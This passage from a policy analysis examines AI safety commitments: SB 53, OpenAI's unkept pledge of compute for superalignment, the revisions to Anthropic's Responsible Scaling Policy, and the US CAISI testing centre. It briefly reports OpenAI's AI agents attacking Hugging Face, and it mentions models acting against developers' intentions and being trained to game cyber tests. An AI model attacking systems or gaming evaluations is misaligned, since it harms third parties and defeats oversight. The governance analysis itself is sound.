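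The law may have encouraged this retreat. Since the start of 2026, a company that ignores its own framework has risked a penalty as well as embarrassment. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise replacing specific promises with general ones, which SB 53 permits. But competition between developers would produce the same result without any law, and so would an honest conclusion that the old thresholds were badly chosen. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its framework in 2026, and companies must now publish an explanation with each material change. Those explanations could help readers distinguish between these motives.

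There is little sign that SB 53 changed much about how developers test and contain their models in the law's first year. The July attack happened while the law was in force. OpenAI then began rewriting its own safety rules, which Constantin attributes to the attack. No public evidence shows that the law prevented worse incidents, though it may have.

Much of the evidence that could change this assessment is not public. The state's first annual reports on critical incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027, according to ZwillGen, a law firm, and they will contain only anonymous totals. Because the law covers so few companies, even those totals may be hard to interpret. Zero reported incidents could mean that the models are safe or that the definition of an incident is narrow. The confidential summaries of internal risks would be more useful, since the July attack began inside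 a company rather than with a product on sale.

Researchers might eventually compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, much as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. But few companies train models large enough to be in either group, and those with less revenue differ from the leaders in many other ways.

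## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House published its first AI commitments, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its computing power to one safety problem. OpenAI could keep this promise without a law or anyone else's consent, because it had already secured the computing power and its own executives decided who could use it. The delegation chain was therefore about as short as possible. Within a year, people familiar with the work said that OpenAI had never kept the promise, while the company maintained that it was doing so.

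### The promise

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, announced a new team that they would lead together. They gave it four years to solve what OpenAI called superintelligence alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans do what humans intend. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute", or computing power, which in practice means time on specialised chips.

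OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

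### What 20 percent could mean

The words "secured to date" exclude computing power that OpenAI bought after July 2023, but it is unclear whether they include chips it had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the 20 percent over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a *Fortune* investigation, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

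Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. Both figures are invented to illustrate how much the readings differ. The table shows how many chips alignment research would receive under each reading. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
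| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 20% of everything OpenAI has each year | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 | 20% |

The last reading leaves out the words "secured to date", but many people understood the promise that way. Under that reading, OpenAI promised fifteen times as much compute as under the second or third.

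OpenAI's later purchases made the difference even more important. The *New Yorker* estimated in April 2026 that the promised fifth was potentially worth more than $1 billion, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, a commentary that quotes the magazine. On that estimate, the whole 2023 stock was worth roughly $5 billion. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Elizabeth Warren lists later commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle, together about 110 times as much. The comparison is rough because OpenAI will presumably spend that money over many years, but a fifth of the 2023 stock is clearly now a small part of what the company uses.

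### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the July 2023 stock. The team got its compute from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more chips between budget rounds, but the leadership routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

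OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to heise online's *AGI*, the news site TechCrunch separately reported that the company had often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

The *New Yorker* reported that the team received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

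The magazine's figure is a share of all OpenAI's compute, while the promise concerned the stock of July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled in the meantime, 1 to 2 percent of it would equal 2 to 4 percent of that stock. This would still be less than 5 percent a year, but it would be consistent with the reading in which most of the compute would come in the fourth year, which began in July 2026.

Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications, so the two accounts may not be independent. Former team members also had reason to resent the company. But Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. Leike made the central complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". There is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but its members were less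 well placed to know how much the rest of the company used for safety.

### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team, about ten months after announcing it, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI was willing to delay releases until they met its safety standards. In Kahn's account, they also wanted to put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

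Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models. Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days after the team ended, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to make recommendations to the board. By late August, Schulman had left too. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) cites former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of human-level or more capable AI remained. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so he must have learned of the later departures from others.

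In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes defended moving the researchers into the wider research division, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may be able to influence it earlier. Kokotajlo said that some former team members were still working on similar projects elsewhere in the company. But the reorganisation removed the one group with a strong interest in claiming the promised compute.

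### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). If so, they asked what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by answering yes.

NDTV (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI was upholding the promise. He wrote that the company had always intended it to cover safety efforts across OpenAI, not just one team. On 1 August Altman repeated that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety across the company.

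The original announcement partly supports this reply. OpenAI had dedicated the compute to a problem that it expected many teams to work on, so the Superalignment team was not entitled to all of the compute. But the problem was aligning superintelligent AI, which the announcement had treated as separate from making current products safer. If OpenAI now counted filters for ChatGPT towards the 20 percent, it would be including that separate work. Altman's version broadened the promise's purpose and also made the promise sound larger by leaving out "secured to date".

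Both sides could be right about the facts. OpenAI might have used a fifth of its 2023 stock of computing power for safety work, broadly defined, while giving the Superalignment team very little.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An auditor would need four pieces of information:

- how much compute OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023, and whether that included future deliveries
- how much compute each safety project has used since then
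- which projects OpenAI counts towards the promise, and why
- how much it plans to provide before the four years end in July 2027

OpenAI has published none of this. It has good commercial reasons to keep its total compute secret, but an auditor could review the totals confidentially and publish only the percentages. If projects on superintelligence alignment had together used 5 percent of the 2023 stock each year, OpenAI would have kept its promise under a defensible reading of it. If it could reach 20 percent only by counting ordinary product safety work, the critics would have the stronger argument.

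OpenAI evidently keeps some records of this kind. In September 2026 it published figures on how it had moved chips between types of model after tightening security the month before. Chips allocated to its Astra models fell by 59.2 percent in a week, while those for other models rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Sorting compute by purpose is harder, because one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, but OpenAI would still need some rule for doing it to know whether it was keeping its promise.

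### Later statements about spending on safety

OpenAI has since published a separate figure of about 20 percent, which measures the compute added by monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the monitoring that the company introduced after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The monitoring uses compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that it covers. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its inference compute, this would add 2 percent to the total. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

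OpenAI also paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These expensive measures show that the company can divert a great deal of compute to safety when its leaders see an urgent danger. The monitoring might count towards the 2023 promise under OpenAI's broad reading, but probably not under a narrow one, since monitoring current models is not the same as working out how to align far more capable ones.

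OpenAI said in August that it was continuing "to invest aggressively" in alignment research. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company invests "heavily" in several approaches. Neither statement specified a share of compute. An OpenAI web page may still have carried the old promise in May 2026, two years after the team's end. *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes the page as saying that OpenAI had established a Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute". It could be an old page that nobody had updated.

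### Why a short chain was not enough

The promise had no budget line of its own, so the team had to compete for chips every quarter. Although the promise seemed to need only one decision, keeping it for four years took 16, one for each quarterly budget. Under Pressman and Wildavsky's formula, if each budget had a 0.95 chance of including the promised share, the chance that all 16 would include it is about 0.44. The decisions were not really independent, however, since much the same executives made them each time.

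OpenAI also did not name an official who would answer for a shortfall. Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement, but other executives decided on their requests for chips. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. In November 2023 he joined the board's brief, failed attempt to remove Altman, and he never returned to work. Five of the sources said the team's difficulties then got worse, although another said they had existed from the start. Bowen's argument for persistence assumes that a sponsor can return with a better offer after a refusal, but while Leike could keep asking for compute, he had little to offer in return.

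Chips were scarce, and using more of them for alignment meant using fewer to train new models or serve customers. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments, which gave credit for published evidence, but publishing documents requires far less of a company than giving up a fifth of its chips. The team had a mandate but did not get the computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised for it.

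Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI's leaders reasonably came to think that testing real models was a better use of compute than preparing for hypothetical ones. But they never withdrew the promise or announced a smaller one, and by Kahn's account the refusals began before they set out their new approach in May 2024. If Murati did say that the commitment had never been realistic, at least one senior executive thought it could not be carried out as announced. Leike told the *New Yorker* that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that the promise helped OpenAI keep staff who cared about safety. A sincere promise can also do this, so his remark does not prove that OpenAI meant it only as a symbol.

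OpenAI could have reserved a fixed number of chips for alignment research in July 2023 and required other teams to justify using them. Instead, the alignment researchers had to justify each request for chips, and executives could refuse it without publicly breaking the promise.

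## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards for them were not ready. This went further than OpenAI's promise on computing power, which OpenAI never formally withdrew. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026 and published its reasons. By then it had carried out a good part of the policy that contained the promise, which makes the case harder to judge than OpenAI's.

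### The if-then rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required the company to have certain safeguards in place before it continued if a model gained a certain dangerous ability. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to help an attacker much.

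A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, for instance by helping them make a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half the tasks in a test for early signs of the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals to steal. Anthropic could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

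Anthropic planned to test models during training each time their "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the level at which it would become dangerous. For example, if that level were 60 units of effective compute, the warnings would start at 10. A model that raised no warning at 9.9 units would be tested again at 39.6, still well short of 60.

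Anthropic's response to a warning depended on what it found:

1. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it would pause training and study the risk.
3. If the test turned out to be too cautious, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume.
4. If the danger was close, it would stay paused until it had defined the next level and put the security measures for it in place.
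5. If the model had already passed the next level, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

In a footnote to the 2023 policy, Anthropic also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify the same danger in its own, because that reasoning could start a "race to the bottom". It said it might loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI, but only in consultation with governments.

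### Nine versions in three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, covers all nine.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First if-then rules and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards; a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two research thresholds instead of one; a threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
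| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More say for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
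| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; new rules on the scope and circulation of risk reports |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the central promise, opening with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated those words. But the company loosened the rules around the promise. From October 2024, staff no longer had to run tests specified in advance and could instead argue that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Signs that a model could replicate itself now led to further testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

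Some of these changes came from experience. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the policy's first year. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, which brought the rules closer to what staff had done. Anthropic explained that the three-month interval had made teams favour frequent tests over good ones. Bottom-up researchers would see this as a sensible adjustment.

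The October 2024 version also widened the exception for emergencies. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The other developer no longer had to resemble a rogue state.

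In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, although the same version added thresholds beyond ASL-3. In May 2025 it changed only a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. It now excluded all insiders compromised by a state, and sophisticated insiders in general.

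Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. That reason is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

### The safeguards Anthropic put into force

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. They included classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous chemical or biological content in requests and answers. Anthropic also controlled which trusted users could bypass the classifiers, paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and tightened security. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers and that it had been able to implement the standard at a reasonable cost.

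Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution, though it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the thresholds. It could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait, so its decision is fairly good evidence that the if-then rules affected its conduct. But the account is the company's own. Some competitors also built similar classifiers, so Anthropic might have done the same without the policy. Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused under the old rules.

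### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
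| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own aims | No such duty; a similar recommendation to the industry at a higher threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards for higher levels, mostly undefined | Public roadmap of dated goals that are "not hard commitments" |
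| Reporting | Reports on the abilities and safeguards of particular models | Risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Outside review | Expert advice on some assessments | Public review, required only for a heavily redacted report on a model past the research threshold |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model capable enough to cross the research threshold. If clear evidence shows that no competitor will have such a model soon, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic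 fears.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. Everyone would be safer if all frontier developers held back, but one developer gains little by holding back alone, because the danger to the world depends on what all of them do. If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the industry.

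The argument depends on how several effects compare. Suppose a careful company's models add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and its competitors' models add 5. A pause removes the 1 point. But if the competitors become more dangerous without the company's research and example, and now add 7 points, the pause has raised the total from 6 to 7. These figures are invented, and they leave out an effect in the other direction, since a company that stays in the race also pushes its competitors to go faster. A pause therefore lowers the total risk if

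*r* + *a* > *s*,

where *r* is the risk from the company's own models, *a* is the risk it adds by making others hurry, and *s* is the risk it removes by making others more careful.

Nobody has measured any of these, and a company that wants to continue has an interest in believing that *s* is large. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), offers some evidence that it is. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it too, and that its safety standards are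 too low to make this a good trade.

Any developer can use the same argument. If five companies each think they are the most careful, none of them will pause. Anthropic also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it described, a careful developer pausing while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's second reason is that thresholds proved harder to measure than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This uncertainty also weakened Anthropic's case for asking governments and other companies to act, and the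 political climate in Washington had turned against regulation.

Anthropic added that it might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The announcement cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a real lack of capacity, but a company can pause without any technical breakthrough, and the original policy included the pause for times when safeguards weren't available. The difficulty of building safeguards makes a pause more likely to be necessary, so only the argument about competition explains why Anthropic should not pause.

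### Critics, and a position in between

Critics object that a promise to pause matters only when the company would otherwise want to continue, so it isn't a commitment if the company can rewrite it at that point. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and counts a promise not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic abandoned. The online discussion of that piece quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who said he had never put any faith in the policy and had been right to call it empty. One reader asked where he had called it empty beforehand.

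Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replied to such objections in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one commenter thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as having an unspoken exception for when competitors did not delay.

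Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception for competitors when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause.

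Williams and Freund still worry that a report finding high risk but justifying a release anyway will cause less outcry than a broken promise. They are also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and mostly decides what to redact, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for the goals on its roadmap, the kind of guarantee that OpenAI's alignment team lacked.

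They also argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation, which it later did. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reports that the company published a proposal for regulation in June, and Amodei outlined a federal law in November.

### Version 3 in practice

Anthropic has carried out several of the new measures. It had launched its planned research projects on unconventional security by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on the risk that models will act against their developers' intentions.

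The evaluator METR, which has employee-like access to Anthropic, reviewed the part of that report on automated AI research. The research threshold is met when AI's own contribution roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The outside review therefore corrected the impression Anthropic gave, although redactions kept METR from sharing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

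On 10 November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and its newest released model had apparently not crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund's point about incentives may help explain the admission, since admitting this no longer risked a compulsory pause. But Anthropic had another reason to be frank, because investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus.

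The old policy would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards for the first model to cross a comparable threshold, and to pause if they weren't ready. Version 3.4 instead lists projects for the company, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious conduct by staff or models. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

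Three weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

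Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, though Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Still, the six-week delay shows that Anthropic could sustain a limited pause while its competitors continued. Williams and Freund's three options don't include a promise of a limited pause, such as stopping for a fixed number of weeks after crossing a threshold. Such a promise would have burdened the company less than an open-ended pause and given outsiders something definite to check.

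### Adaptation or abandonment

Four questions help distinguish adapting a policy from abandoning it: did the policy provide for the change, who approved the change, was the public notified, and did safeguards become weaker?

Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, but in 2023 it expected most revisions to be incremental and explicitly refused to treat competitors' risks as an excuse. The exception it added in 2024 comes closer to the reasoning of 2026, but it applied only if a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Instead of invoking this exception, Anthropic removed the general promise in anticipation of a race with such competitors.

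Every version of the policy has required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board does not need consent from the trust or from anyone outside the company. Anthropic therefore needed very few approvals both to adopt the policy in 2023 and to drop its main promise later.

Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The timing complied with the company's own notice rule, and Anthropic gave a detailed explanation of the kind California now requires for material changes. But staff who had joined because of the promise, and officials who had relied on it, had no public opportunity to object before the change.

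Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections already in force and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. But it lowered the level of protection it had promised for more dangerous models, including security against state-backed theft.

The timing counts somewhat against Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 it said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's job, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, along with the duty to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, which covered similar material.

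The revisions of 2024 and 2025 mostly changed how Anthropic pursued its aim of keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, and most of them look like adaptation. Version 3.0 changed the aim itself, so Anthropic can now release a model whose risks it considers high if it believes that releasing the model leaves the world better off than withholding it. Anthropic had presented the pause to governments and the public as a commitment about its own models, though it would say that its purpose was always to reduce the total risk of catastrophe and that a pause was only a means to that. It abandoned the commitment openly and for reasons that deserve serious consideration, and it kept much of the policy around it.

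Competition and a change of mind explain more of this than long chains of approval and missing staff, which explain little because Anthropic could have paused on its own authority. The company has said it will extend the current delay if its safety and security work isn't satisfactory by January 2027. It will be a listed company when it makes that decision, and it will have no obligation to wait.

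## The US government's centre for testing AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly judged for themselves whether they kept their promises. Since 2023 the US government has also had a small centre in the Commerce Department, which has gone by three names, to examine their models. It has completed dozens of evaluations with the companies' consent, some before the models were released. But it has little money, no law sets out its duties, and in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its results. Britain's equivalent has a far larger budget, so comparing the two helps show how much of the US centre's trouble comes from a lack of money.

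### Three names

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

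By October 2026 the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a presidential order that told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new name probably follows from that order.

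| Name | Main tasks | Means |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Test models by agreement with developers; write guidelines for testing and transparency | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; a $10 million loan for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Test for national security risks; assess Chinese models; develop voluntary standards; act as industry's main contact in government | About $15 million in fiscal 2026; agreements with five developers by May 2026 |
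| CAISSI, 2026 | Much the same, with "SI" in place of "AI" | $10 million a year; no permanent director |

The centre's current task list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same staff therefore look for dangers in American companies' models and defend those companies' interests abroad. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth.

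### Testing by agreement

The centre made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both agreements continued under updated terms.

That month the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part.

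Developers often reduce or remove the safeguards on the models they give the centre. A test of the public version would largely measure how well the model refuses harmful requests, but a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out. Testers can find out what an attacker would gain by getting round the safeguards if they test the model without them.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many took place before release, or whether any led a developer to change or delay a model. In Van Meter and Van Horn's terms, the figure is good evidence of performance but little evidence of impact.

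The agreements are voluntary, and nothing obliges a developer to act on a bad result. They are also hard for outsiders to examine. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that in the same month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing the three new agreements.

### The testing framework of June 2026

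On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models before release. It would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
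2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

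The 30 days are a maximum. A developer that plans to give its partners a model on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September or on 29 September, and either date would fit the order. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) described the window as at least 30 days before public release, which would be a much stronger rule than the one Trump signed. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

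The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements. The order also rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

The Commerce Department has only a minor part in designing the government's new process for testing AI models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the design and must consult the department through NIST's director. According to BGR, the May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary in the consultation. The government's most experienced testers of AI models therefore have no formal control over the process, although Transformer cites reports that they would play a "crucial" role in practice.

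The administration nearly met its 60-day deadline, which fell on 1 August. On 4 August, officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the framework. Six offices had a say in designing it, so Pressman and Wildavsky's model would have predicted some delay. But the president had set the deadline and his staff were managing the work, which probably made agreement easier.

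Outsiders can't tell how well the framework works, because the administration decided not to publish it. The thresholds, the models covered and the list of trusted partners are secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". One reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret is that developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, but that doesn't apply to a list of partners or a description of the procedure.

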